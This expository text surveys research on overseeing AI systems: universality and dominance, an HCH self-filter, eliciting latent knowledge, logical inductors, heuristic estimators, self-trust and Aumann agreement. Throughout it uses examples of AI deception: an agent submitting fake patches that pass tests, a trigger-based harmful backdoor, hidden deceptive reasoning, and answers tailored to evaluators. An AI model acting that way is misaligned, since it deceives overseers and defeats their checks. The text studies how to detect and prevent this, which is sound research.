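Dominance is attractive mainly because it would repair the argument for overseeing a trained agent. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent that is supposed to write an original story might copy one from an obscure book the overseer has never read. Christiano reworked his argument in 2019, replacing the requirement that the overseer know everything the agent knows with the requirement that it be universal.

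Let C be the agent, let X₁ and X₂ be the values of two possible actions by your standards, and let Y = X₁ − X₂. A rates each action by estimating its value, and the agent takes the action with the higher rating. Suppose it takes the first, so that E_A[Y] > 0. This is a nice fact about A's beliefs, so call it Φ. By the definition,

E[Y | Φ] = E[E_A[Y] | Φ] > 0.

You should therefore also expect the first action to be better. The conclusion still follows if you add to Φ any nice fact about what the agent believed.

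The coding overseer lacked that addition. Suppose you learn that the agent is nearly certain its patch is fake, and you think the agent is right. You now expect the patch to be worth almost nothing. If A dominates the agent, you must expect A to rate the patch at almost nothing too. An overseer that still gives it 8 out of 10 therefore does not dominate the agent.

Total Trust, applied to Y with a threshold of 0, is enough for the first step of the argument, so a modest overseer could support that step. To also cover the agent's beliefs, the threshold rule would have to hold even after you learned them. That condition would still be weaker than dominance, because it would not require A to be certain of its own opinions.

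Christiano also argues that dominance protects A from being tricked, at least as far as you can foresee. Suppose C proposes a design for a computer with a hidden backdoor. If C has good reason to think the backdoor will work, A will know about it. C might still succeed by luck if it relies on an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be true. Christiano accepts this risk because he doesn't think you can ask for an overseer that is never wrong. To guard against someone trying many versions of C until one succeeds, he suggests treating the whole search as the computation that A has to dominate.

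The argument assumes that the agent takes whichever action A would rate higher. This may stop being true when the agent meets a situation unlike those in training. For instance, an agent might have learned to behave well until it sees the prime factors of a particular enormous number, and then to do something harmful. Shah points out that the agent doesn't really know in advance that it will do this, so an overseer who knows everything the agent knows may not see it coming. Christiano proposes training an adversary to look for situations where the agent would behave unacceptably. The adversary could describe a situation in which the agent sees the factors without having to find the factors itself.

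### A filter for HCH

HCH might itself need supervision. With enough people in the tree, ideas could spread because people are inclined to repeat them, whether or not they are true. Summarizing the problem, Shah imagines 10¹⁰⁰ people and suggests that selection among ideas there would be much stronger than the selection that produced humans. This selection could create a harmful computation that runs on top of the people in HCH, even though each of them means well.

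Christiano responds by having HCH check its own work. The filter takes a complete record of the questions, sub-questions and answers, and treats it as potentially malicious. It uses HCH to find the best argument that the record contains a problem, and then to judge whether the record is unacceptable given that argument. It does this three times and takes a majority vote. If the majority finds the record unacceptable, the system returns a rejection symbol instead of the answer. The answers the filter relies on also pass through the filter.

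The filter must be universal because the argument against a malicious computation may be hard to find. If the computation is trying to subvert HCH, it in some sense contains information about why the attempt might work. A filter that dominates the computation will also have this information and can reject the record.

Suppose each HCH computation of a given size has an independent probability ε of becoming malicious. If the filter needs k times as much computation, each check goes wrong with probability about kε, and at least two of the three checks go wrong with probability about 3k²ε². If ε is one in a million and k is 10, the filter fails about three times in ten billion. If k is 1,000, it fails about three times in a million, which is more often than ε and so gives no assurance. The amount of computation needed to dominate another computation therefore matters as much as whether dominating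 it is possible.

The calculation also holds only if the checks fail independently. If a particular input reliably misleads people, all three checks could fail together and the vote would not help. Christiano hopes that only a small part of a computation can be malicious when it runs on well-meaning people, so that a small version of the filter could catch it. Shah found this part of the proposal hard to understand and thought it needed a concrete example.

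### Computations that are hard to dominate

Most of the difficult cases Christiano discusses have the same structure. C tries many programs on old questions with known answers, keeps one that predicts the answers well, and uses it on new questions. You may have no idea how the program works, but its record gives you a reason to trust it, so A can't ignore it. If an image classifier has learned that a certain curve usually appears in pictures of dogs, A has to be able to use that information.

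*Deduction.* Suppose the program C answers questions about poker by applying a few rules, one of which is that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he lies. HCH can follow the deductions, check how well the rules predict past hands, and use Bayes' rule to work out how far to trust them. Suppose the rules should be right in nine hands out of ten if they are true, and they have been right in all of the last twenty. This record is about 127,000 times more likely if the rules are true than if they are no better than a coin toss. If HCH initially gave the rules a one in a thousand chance of being true, it should now be 99% confident in them. If it gave them a one in a million chance, because C had tried many rules or these were very complicated, it should now be only 11% confident. Once HCH trusts the rules, it can repeat the deductions and reach all of C's conclusions.

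*Physical models.* Suppose instead that the program simulates, atom by atom, a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. You might reasonably say that C has many beliefs about Alice and Bob, although its code never mentions people. To match those beliefs, HCH needs a bridging hypothesis, a theory of how atoms' positions correspond to facts about people. HCH can search for a correspondence that explains things it already knows about the room. Christiano hopes that finding one will not be much harder than C's original search. C must have found a model of physics that explained many facts about people, so the model should already contain part of the correspondence.

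The hardest case is a method that works well but doesn't resemble human thinking. In Christiano's example, C forecasts the stock market by filling in a large grid of numbers. Each row and each column stands for an uncertain claim, and the number where they meet represents the probability that both are true. The known facts limit these numbers. For instance, if claims *i* and *j* together imply claim *k*, the number for *i* and *j* can't be greater than the number for *i* and *k*. C picks the grid within these limits that has the largest log determinant, a measure calculated from the whole grid, and takes its forecast from the top left corner.

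You can ascribe a belief to C for every number in the grid. Suppose the limits fix the probability of rain at 0.6 and of a train strike at 0.5, with no other constraint on either. If the grid also includes a claim that is known to be true, this method assigns a probability of 0.3 to rain and a strike together, as if the two were independent. But the grid has no labels, so A would have to work out which rows stand for rain and strikes before it could use the 0.3.

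Christiano can give a partial argument for why this method should produce accurate beliefs, but he doesn't think A can count on finding one. The argument could be much harder to find than the method, and a version people could understand might be much longer than the method. Some good methods may have no such argument. A would then have to learn how to interpret the grid, and how far to trust it, from the method's success.

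Christiano suggests how this might happen. A could suppose it is a coincidence that the grid fits the known facts under one way of labelling its rows, and another coincidence that it makes good forecasts. Or it could suppose that, under this labelling, the real world tends to fit grids with large log determinants, which would explain both facts. If the second explanation is simpler overall, a careful Bayesian will come to prefer it and start to believe the rest of the grid. Christiano hopes it will be simpler exactly when you would trust the grid on reflection. He calls the discussion speculative and notes that he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applies to it.

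He is more optimistic about computations that are trusted because of reasoning. People often trust code they have barely tested because they understand why it should work. Similarly, C might contain a process that designs a new method and uses it without much testing. If A dominates the designer, it already understands why the designer expected the method to work, and it can build on that understanding when it studies the method.

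### Including the training process

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, points out that you can apply the definition to the wrong computation. *Nuances with ascription universality* (Hubinger 2019) begins with an AI system that is trying to deceive its programmers and whose hidden reasoning contains beliefs it doesn't state. A lookup table that lists everything the system would say is just as deceptive, but it does no reasoning, so someone who looks only for beliefs inside it may find nothing wrong.

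Much of the computation behind an AI system's behaviour can happen during training, without leaving any trace of the reasons for that behaviour in the finished system. This is possible even though nobody expects AI systems to be giant lookup tables. Hubinger thinks it could happen during distillation, when a powerful amplified system trains a simpler model to imitate another system. In the coding example, training might produce an agent that responds to a certain kind of test with a certain kind of patch, without representing the fact that the patch is fake, so an overseer who knew everything the agent believed would still give the patch an 8.

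Christiano agreed in reply that the training process is what matters. In his terms, A can easily dominate the lookup table, because the table does no thinking. A should instead be compared with the process that produced the table, which may be hard to dominate. Most of his own difficult examples have this form, since they include both a program and the search that found it. Hubinger adds that this could make a guarantee much harder to obtain in practice, because researchers might need to understand everything that happened during an AI system's training as well as everything inside the finished system.

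### Whether HCH or debate is universal

Christiano hoped that HCH and debate would be universal, but neither the replies to his post nor later commentary contains a proof or a refutation. A proof would first need a precise account of which ascriptions are reasonable. Possible counterexamples include methods that work for no reason anyone can find and, for debate, obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate.

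*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents an impossibility theorem about a related problem, training an AI system to report what it believes, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. In the paper's example, the system reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. The developers have no measurements of sunshine, so they can't directly reward correct answers about it.

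Training might produce a system that honestly gives its best guess about the sunshine, or one that says whatever its evaluators would judge to be true. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both systems can get perfect scores. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method can guarantee the honest system if its feedback depends only on the system's behaviour.

The theorem doesn't rule out that HCH or debate could be universal. It doesn't cover overseers that examine a system's internal workings, as Christiano's practical versions do. Friedl and colleagues also assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model of the world, and they leave aside differences in computing power, which are central to universality. But their result bears on the AI assistants a practical overseer would rely on. Christiano's definition treats A's answers as A's beliefs, so if developers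 train those assistants only by judging their answers, A may never state some of what the assistants know.

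## Reasoners with limited computation: logical inductors and heuristic estimators

An overseer built from many copies of one person may have no more evidence than that person does. If its answers deserve more trust, it is because more thinking went into them. The textbook proof of iterated expectation doesn't cover this advantage, so researchers have looked for versions of the law that apply to reasoners with limited time.

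### A distant digit of pi

Let X be 1 if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and 0 if it isn't. If you haven't worked out the digit, 0.1 seems a sensible estimate of X, and you would gladly defer to anyone who had. But the laws of probability rule out 0.1. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Logical Induction*. A statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, she must be equally sure of that, by the same argument.

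In the partition model, E[X] equals X before anyone calculates anything, so the law of iterated expectations reduces to 1 = 1 or 0 = 0.

Real uncertainty usually mixes facts you haven't observed with consequences you haven't worked out. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a computer whose program you know. You may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see, or because the program works out whether a distant digit of pi is even and you haven't done that calculation. You could settle the digit by calculation alone, but you would have to look at the coin.

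One possible fix is to let a statement be less probable than something that implies it until someone proves the implication. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several rules of this kind. These rules permit a probability of 0.1, but some further principle has to explain why 0.9 would be unreasonable.

The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that this test is fair only if the bookmaker knows no more than you. If you assign probability 0.1 to each possible value of a digit you haven't calculated, a bookmaker who has calculated it can profit from you, but this doesn't show a flaw in your reasoning. It would show a flaw if you kept losing to someone whose method was quick enough for you to have used.

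### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. Every day, a reasoner sets prices for mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems as it proves them. Traders can buy and sell at the reasoner's prices, using any strategy that a computer can work out in time polynomial in the day number, so they have more time to compute on later days.

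The reasoner is a logical inductor if none of these traders can exploit it, which roughly means that none can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*).

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the most the trader could have lost is the $9.50 spent by day 19. From then on every share is certain to be worth $1, so each purchase gains 50 cents, and after 1,000 days the trader is $500 ahead. A logical inductor can't keep the price at 50 cents forever, because the trader's profit would grow without limit while the most it could have lost stayed at $9.50.

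A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose at least one of two sentences must be true, though neither has a proof, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once the published theorems establish that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are together worth at least $10.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. Their program simulates the traders, gives each a budget and combines them into a single trader. On day *n* it searches for prices at which this trader would gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars, however the open questions turn out, so its total gains over all time are at most $1. Such prices always exist because the traders must respond gradually to prices, a restriction that will matter again when sentences refer to themselves.

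If pi's later digits are hard to predict, a logical inductor gives a probability of about 10% to "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7" for large *n*. If it priced these shares at 15 cents indefinitely, a trader could sell one each day and pay out $1 about one time in ten, gaining 5 cents a day on average.

These results are about what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues give no useful limit on how long an inductor takes to become sensible, and they call the program theoretically interesting but impractical.

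### Trusting a later self

Let E be the inductor's expectation today, and let A be the same inductor on some later day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

E[X] ≈ E[E_A[X]].

The sign ≈ means that the gap between the two sides shrinks towards zero as the days pass, provided that a computer can quickly write down each day's question. Suppose the question on day *n* is whether the *n*th digit of pi is a 7, and A will have had time to calculate the answer. A's estimate will be close to 1 or 0. Today's inductor gives a probability of about 0.1 that A's estimate will be close to 1, so its average forecast of A's estimate is about 0.1, the same as its own estimate.

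This result doesn't require a partition. Roughly, if the inductor's 10-cent shares would predictably sell for 30 cents on average, a trader could buy them now and sell them later.

The average form allowed some very bad advisers in earlier cases, so it matters that Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a conditional result. For bounded quantities, it says roughly that

E[X | E_A[X] > t] ≈ E[E_A[X] | E_A[X] > t].

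This has the same form as Christiano's dominance condition, with a fact about A's beliefs in place of Φ. For the truth of a sentence, they derive a threshold rule like the one in Total Trust:

E[X | E_A[X] > t] ≥ t, approximately.

Even if a logical inductor now assigns a conjecture a low probability, it assigns the conjecture a probability of at least about 95% conditional on its later probability being above 95%.

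The inductor places this trust in its own later self, which has seen every theorem the current inductor has seen and has had more time to learn from them. A human who consults an AI system has no guarantee that the system has seen everything the human has seen and had more time to learn from it. The theorem proves that extra thinking alone can justify deference, but it doesn't establish which other reasoners deserve it.

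### Why the threshold has to be gradual

The threshold rule is false if taken literally. Let L be the sentence "A's probability for L is below 0.5". Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. If you learn that A's probability for L is at least 0.5, you know that L is false. Your probability for L should then be 0, but the rule requires it to be at least 0.5.

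To see how Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this, write the rule without a conditional. Let X be 1 if L is true and 0 if it is false, and let w be 1 when A's probability is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The rule then requires

E[X × w] ≥ t × E[w].

The sudden jump in w is replaced by a gradual rise from 0 to 1 as A's probability moves through a narrow band just above t.

The change works because A's probability for L approaches 0.5, and gets so close that no quick trader can tell whether it will be above or below. If it were clearly below 0.5, L would be true and traders would buy shares in it, and if it were clearly above, L would be false and they would sell. Because traders have to respond gradually, there is a price between those at which they buy and those at which they sell where they do neither. If they could switch instantly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, no price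 would balance the market.

For illustration, suppose A's probability will be 0.49999 or 0.50001, each with probability one half.

| | Sudden jump at 0.5 | Gradual rise from 0.5 to 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| w if A says 0.49999 | 0 | 0 |
| w if A says 0.50001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| E[X × w] | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 × E[w] | 0.25 | 0.00025 |

With the sudden jump, the rule would require 0 to be at least 0.25. With the gradual rise, the inequality fails by only 0.00025, and the theorem allows a small error that vanishes over time. The inductor assigns L a probability near 0 when told that A's probability for L is exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 when told that A's probability is extremely close to 0.5.

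A person would face the same problem if a friend had a very precise brain scanner. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine the friend asking how confident you are that at 10am tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become sure that the claim is true, you should expect the scanner to show that you are wrong, and if you become sure that it is false, you will make it true. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell what the scanner will show. An inductor in this position falls below 80% about 80% of the time, so about 80% of such claims are true and its forecasts are calibrated.

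### Predictions that change what they predict

Ordinary forecasts can also affect their subject. Suppose the company's staff read the overseer's forecast, p, of a plan's success and work harder when it is low, so that the true chance is 0.9 − 0.5p. A forecast of 0.9 would reduce the chance to 0.45. The only forecast that remains accurate after publication is 0.6, since 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. If the staff's response is abrupt, there may be no such forecast. Suppose they relax whenever the forecast is 50% or more, which cuts the chance from 80% to 20%. Then no forecast is accurate, because any figure below 50% leads to an 80% chance and any other leads to a 20% chance. The overseer could copy the inductor and hover around 50%, landing just below it half the time. The plans would then succeed half the time, though the staff would be reacting to meaninglessly small differences. There can also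 be more than one accurate forecast. If investors stay only when the forecast is at least 50%, and the plan has an 80% chance if they stay and a 20% chance if they leave, then both 80% and 20% are accurate once published. You would be right to believe either, but you would much prefer the overseer to publish 80%. An adviser in this position is choosing the outcome as well as predicting it, and you can't tell from its calibration whether it chose well.

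### Estimates that follow from arguments

A logical inductor learns which prediction methods to trust from their track records. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, want an estimator that relies instead on the reasons for an estimate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies hypothetical programs that take a mathematical expression and a set of formal arguments about it, and return a best guess of the expression's value.

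The arguments don't have to be proofs. For example, if N is a billion, about one in a billion numbers near eᴺ is prime, so there should be about 1,000 primes between eᴺ and eᴺ + 1000N. You can be quite confident that there are between 500 and 2,000, though proving it might take an impossibly long calculation.

Like a program that checks proofs, a heuristic estimator needs somebody else to supply the arguments. Christiano and colleagues want it to treat the parts of a problem as independent unless an argument connects them. They also want its estimate of a sum to equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and its estimates to be consistent with any proof it has been given. For example, if an argument proves that a quantity isn't negative, the estimate shouldn't be negative.

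The running example estimates X, the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the estimator treats each of the twenty digits as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so it expects 4.5 for each and estimates X as 90. Given a proof that the digit for √101 is 5, it changes its estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings the estimate back to 90. With all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true total, 78.

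### Errors the estimator cannot foresee

Christiano and colleagues start from the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. To apply this to deference, let E be the estimator given your arguments, and let E_A be the same estimator given A's. Neither is an average over possible worlds, so someone has to design in the laws that expectations satisfy automatically.

The first property, iterated estimation, requires that if A has all your arguments and perhaps more,

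E[E_A[X]] = E[X].

Suppose you have the proof about √101, and A has that proof and the one about √102. If *d* is the digit for √102, A's estimate of X is 5 + *d* + 18 × 4.5 = 86 + *d*. You haven't read the proof about √102, so your estimate of *d* is 4.5 and your estimate of A's estimate is 90.5, which is also your estimate of X. The digit is 4, so A says 90, but you had no reason to expect A's estimate to be lower than yours.

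Error orthogonality is a more demanding property. It involves a further adviser, B, who estimates some quantity Z. If A has all your arguments and all of B's, then

E[(X − E_A[X]) × E_B[Z]] = 0.

In words, you can't use B's estimate of Z to predict whether A's estimate of X is too high or too low. For example, let Z be the digit for √101, and suppose A and B both have a proof of its value but you don't. If the digit is *z*, B estimates Z as *z* and A estimates X as *z* + 85.5. A's error is the sum of the other nineteen digits minus 85.5. You estimate that error at zero whatever *z* is, so your estimate of the product is also zero.

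The next table shows why A must have everyone's arguments.

| Who has the proof about √101 | Estimate of the product |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0 |
| Only you | (90.5 − 90) × 4.5 = 2.25 |
| Only B | 8.25 |

If you alone have the proof, you know that A's estimate of 90 should be 90.5. If B alone has it, A's error tends to be higher when B's estimate is higher, and 8.25 is the variance of a digit equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. You could then use B's estimate to improve on A's. If B said 9, you would raise A's 90 to 94.5.

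Error orthogonality rules out advisers that iterated estimation allows. For the adviser who exaggerated after watching two coin tosses, the errors average zero, but the error multiplied by the report averages −0.375, because the high reports are too high. Error orthogonality can also yield the conditional form of iterated expectation. Let Z be 1 if A's estimate of X is y, and 0 otherwise. If B is A, and A can tell what its own estimate is, error orthogonality implies that X averages y in your estimation when A's estimate is y.

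### Two ways to build an estimator

The most direct approach is to look for a program that has both properties. Christiano and colleagues see two difficulties. First, a program might satisfy iterated estimation just by detecting when it is asked about its own future estimate and repeating its present one. They don't know whether this trick would still work in a program that also respected proofs and added up its estimates correctly. Second, even the simplest equation you can derive from these properties contains the estimator's own code, so it gives little help to someone who hasn't written that code yet.

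They therefore try replacing the estimator's estimates of its own errors with the actual errors, averaged over many similar problems. An estimate is accurate with respect to some predictor if its error is uncorrelated with that predictor. For example, let X = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent standard normal variables, and take 3b as the estimate. Its error, 2a, averages zero and is uncorrelated with the estimate itself. But the error multiplied by a averages 2, so anyone who knew a could improve the estimate by adding 2a.

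Linear regression can combine several estimates accurately, because it finds the weights for which no such improvement is possible. Christiano and colleagues test this approach on two easily stated problems.

The first is to estimate the average product of several normally distributed variables, each with mean zero. A known formula gives this as a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs, and each term is the product of the pairs' covariances. Four variables can be paired off in 3 ways and twenty variables in 654,729,075, so an argument might cover only some of the pairings. Combining two arguments requires knowing how much they overlap. Suppose each covers 100 pairings, and the covariances are independent standard normal numbers. Regression gives each argument a weight of 1 if they share no pairings, 2/3 if they share 50, and 1/2 if they are identical. In general,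 though, counting the shared pairings is as hard as counting the solutions to a large logic puzzle, which nobody knows how to do quickly.

Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no fast method can combine these arguments with perfect accuracy. Their method estimates the overlap from random samples and gives approximately accurate answers, but it can become extremely slow when two arguments cover almost exactly the same pairings.

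Their other problem is estimating the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but with no minus signs. For a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The permanent of a large matrix is very hard to calculate, but there are simple estimates based on the row totals, the column totals or the total of the whole matrix. For the matrix above, these estimates are 10.5, 12 and 12.5, respectively.

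Regression again gives accurate weights, this time for matrices whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. For a two-by-two matrix, the row and column estimates get weights of 2/3 each, which gives 15 in the example, worse than either estimate alone. Including the whole-matrix estimate can make the answer negative even when no entry is negative and the permanent therefore can't be. A more natural way to combine the three is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the whole-matrix estimate. This gives 10.5 × 12 ÷ 12.5 = 10.08, very close to the true permanent, and is never negative for matrices like this one, but it fails the accuracy tests.

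Christiano and colleagues think perhaps the greatest weakness of this approach is that accuracy depends on a seemingly arbitrary choice of which collection of problems to average over. The poor result of 15 also illustrates this weakness. They conclude that accuracy is no substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality, and they have no other formal property that they find satisfactory.

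### Selected arguments and neural networks

Even an estimator with both properties could be misled by valid arguments if someone chose which ones to show it. In the square-root example, the four highest digits are 9, 9, 8 and 8. An advocate who had worked out all twenty could present proofs of only those four. An estimator that ignored how the proofs were chosen would estimate the total as 34 + 16 × 4.5 = 106, when it is actually 78. An estimator that accounted for the advocate's selection could infer that none of the other digits is a 9 and estimate 34 + 16 × 4 = 98. The coding agent that searched for patches its overseer would overrate created the same problem.

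Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an estimator should have to detect this kind of selection. They suggest penalising arguments for each calculation they contain, which would favour short explanations over long lists of convenient facts. The penalty would help people search for good arguments, but an estimator given bad arguments could still be misled.

Researchers study heuristic estimators because they hope to use them on neural networks. If a network does something terrible once in a million runs, you would need about a million test runs to expect to see it once. A formal proof that the network is safe may be too long for anyone to find, and human-readable explanations work only if people can understand the concepts the network uses. A heuristic argument wouldn't have to be certain or easy to read.

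One application would be to notice when a network does well for an unusual reason. If a heuristic argument explained why the coding agent's patches normally pass their tests, a patch that passed by exploiting the tests might stand out, because the explanation wouldn't cover it. Christiano and colleagues also describe a newer view of such arguments as models of how a network's internal activity is distributed. All of this depends on finding an estimator that combines arguments sensibly.

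### Trust without predicting the answer

The inductor trusts its later self about a digit it hasn't calculated, and the estimator forecasts the effect of a proof it hasn't read. Any useful account of trust has to work this way, because you wouldn't need an adviser if you could predict everything it would tell you. Demski and colleagues call this requirement the Vingean Principle, a name from earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Your trust has to be based on general facts about how the adviser reasons.

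Demski and colleagues apply the principle to decisions. They say you trust an agent if you wouldn't modify it given the chance. They mainly ask whether an AI system would leave its own later decisions alone, since a system with good safeguards might otherwise remove them. They also have in mind people deciding whether to trust AI systems, and AI systems that should let people correct them.

Earlier research studied agents that needed a proof that their successors would act well. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can't prove in general that whatever it can prove is true, so an agent has trouble proving that a successor that reasons just as it does will act well. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that agents who reason with probabilities don't have this problem, and Demski and colleagues build on his observation.

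An agent can have reason to modify its later self even when their goals are the same. Suppose a being that predicts you perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once you have seen heads, paying loses you $10 and gains you nothing. An agent that reconsiders at that point will refuse, so before the toss it would want to change its later self into one that pays.

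Under updateless decision theory, an agent acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting in advance, which removes this conflict. In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, provided that its success depends only on its outward behaviour. This holds because any such plan has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without self-modification. But they find the result unsatisfying, since an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later decision.

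In another version, the agent chooses each action separately, without knowing its other choices, so it may coordinate poorly with itself. Suppose it must press a green or red button twice, and earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability q, green is worth 10 × (1 − q) dollars and red is worth 5q. It will press red whenever q is above 2/3, and it could gain by forcing itself to press green both times.

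Demski and colleagues first rule out such traps by assumption, and then object that this almost assumes the agent's decisions are trustworthy. Their main theorem reaches the same conclusion, that the agent doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action, from five more detailed assumptions:

- Each self-modification fixes the agent's response to one other situation, and can't trigger further modifications.
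- Fixing a response is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way outwardly when the agent was going to give that response anyway.
- The agent expects its own choice in the other situation to turn out at least as well as the best response it could fix now.
- The response that looks best on its own is also the best when the agent considers both situations together.
- The agent knows what procedure it will use to decide, though not which action the procedure will select.

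Suppose an agent could force itself to sell its shares tomorrow. By the second assumption, forcing the sale is worth only as much as selling would be if the agent were going to sell anyway. That is at most the value of the best response the agent could fix in advance. By the third assumption, the agent expects tomorrow's free choice to be worth at least that much. So it gains nothing by forcing itself to sell, even though it doesn't know whether it will sell.

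The result depends mostly on the third assumption, which Demski and colleagues acknowledge comes close to breaking the Vingean Principle. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. If the best response the agent could fix today is worth 6, it must expect its later choice to be worth at least 6. A reasoner with limited time might reasonably worry that its later self will miscalculate. The conclusion is also modest, since an agent that doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself might still do so when indifferent. And the agent's later self shares its goals and prior, whereas a company can't assume that its overseer shares either with it.

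Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches. They would like to make them more realistic by replacing the idealised agent with something like a logical inductor, but this creates new problems. An inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so it may be unwise to honour the commitments those beliefs would have recommended. On any given day, an inductor also has beliefs about only finitely many sentences, and a sentence describing all of those beliefs would be too long to be among those sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that extra conditions would overcome these problems, but they have not yet proved a theorem for such an agent.

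## Two parties who exchange predictions until they agree

A doctor and a diagnostic model may each have evidence that the other lacks, so neither should simply defer. They can instead take turns stating predictions, each revising in response to the other. If both reason perfectly from a shared prior, they will end up with the same estimate, though it may be much worse than the one they would have reached by pooling their evidence.

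### Aumann's theorem

A fact is common knowledge between you and A if you both know it, each of you knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people share a prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if they have completely different evidence.

The proof uses the law of iterated expectations twice. Let C be the smallest set of worlds that contains the actual one and doesn't split any of your cells or A's. Anything that is common knowledge is true throughout C. So if it is common knowledge that your estimate is x and A's is y, your estimate is x in each of your cells inside C, and A's is y in each of A's. Averaging over your cells gives E[X | C] = x, and averaging over A's gives E[X | C] = y. Since you share a prior, E[X | C] is the same for both of you,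 so x = y.

You and A can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann shows this with four equally likely worlds, which you can picture as a machine with a fault in one of its four parts. The warranty covers parts 1 and 4, and X is 1 if the fault is in one of them. You know whether the fault is in the first two parts or the last two. A knows only whether it is in part 4.

Suppose the fault is in part 1. You put the chance that the warranty covers it at 1/2, and A puts it at 1/3. You can work out A's estimate. A can also work out yours, because you would say 1/2 wherever the fault was. But A doesn't know that you know its estimate. As far as A can tell, the fault might be in part 3. If it were, you couldn't rule out part 4, and if the fault were in part 4, A would be certain that the warranty covered it.

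If you now talk, the disagreement disappears.

| Speaker | Estimate | What the listener learns |
|---|---|---|
| You | 1/2 | Nothing, since you would say this wherever the fault was |
| A | 1/3 | The fault isn't in part 4, which you knew |
| You | 1/2 | The fault isn't in part 3, or you would now say 0 |
| A | 1/2 | Nothing new |

You gave A the same estimate twice, and A learned something only from the second. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that, for any number n, there is a case in which two people repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 steps and then agree at the next. Each repetition rules out some possibilities, even though an onlooker would think the conversation was getting nowhere.

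If there are finitely many possible worlds, the conversation must end, because the parties can rule out worlds only finitely many times. Once no announcement can surprise either party, their estimates are common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, a 2026 paper, proves that if the estimates are only approximately common knowledge, the difference between them is still bounded.

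### Agreeing without pooling what you know

Suppose you hold one random bit, A holds another, and X is 1 if the bits differ. You each predict 1/2 for X, so you agree at once. But if either of you revealed your bit, the other would know X. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that agreement doesn't guarantee that the parties have combined their information.

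The same thing could happen at the company. You know which of two date formats a customer wants, and an AI system knows which one its program uses. If each format is equally likely on both sides, you will each put the chance of a mismatch at 50%. Both predictions are perfectly calibrated but, like the adviser who always expected 1.5 heads, the AI system has told you nothing new. To find out whether the formats match, you would have to ask which one the program uses.

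Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that a prior chosen at random would almost never produce such a case. If each bit were 1 with probability 0.6, A would say 60% when holding a 0 and 40% when holding a 1. You would then know A's bit, and therefore X. But this depends on A reporting its estimate precisely. If each bit were 1 with probability 0.501, A's estimate would be 50.1% or 49.9%. Both round to 50%, so a report in whole percentages would not reveal A's bit.

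An estimate can also hide how much evidence is behind it. Aumann imagines two people who want to predict a coin's next toss and initially regard every possible bias as equally likely. Suppose you are one of them and A is the other. You have seen heads three times in four tosses, so you put the chance of heads at 2/3. A says 1/3. If A has seen four tosses with one head, together you have seen four heads and four tails, and you should both say 1/2. If A has seen a single tail, you should both say 4/7. Your first estimates are the same in both cases. Exchanging further estimates will bring you to agreement, but you would agree immediately if you told each other what you saw.

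### How long agreement takes

In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how long these conversations have to be. He found that when X lies between 0 and 1, two people with a shared prior can agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after about 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of how much either of them knows. He had suspected that the conversations might have to be extremely long, which would have explained why honest, rational people go on disagreeing.

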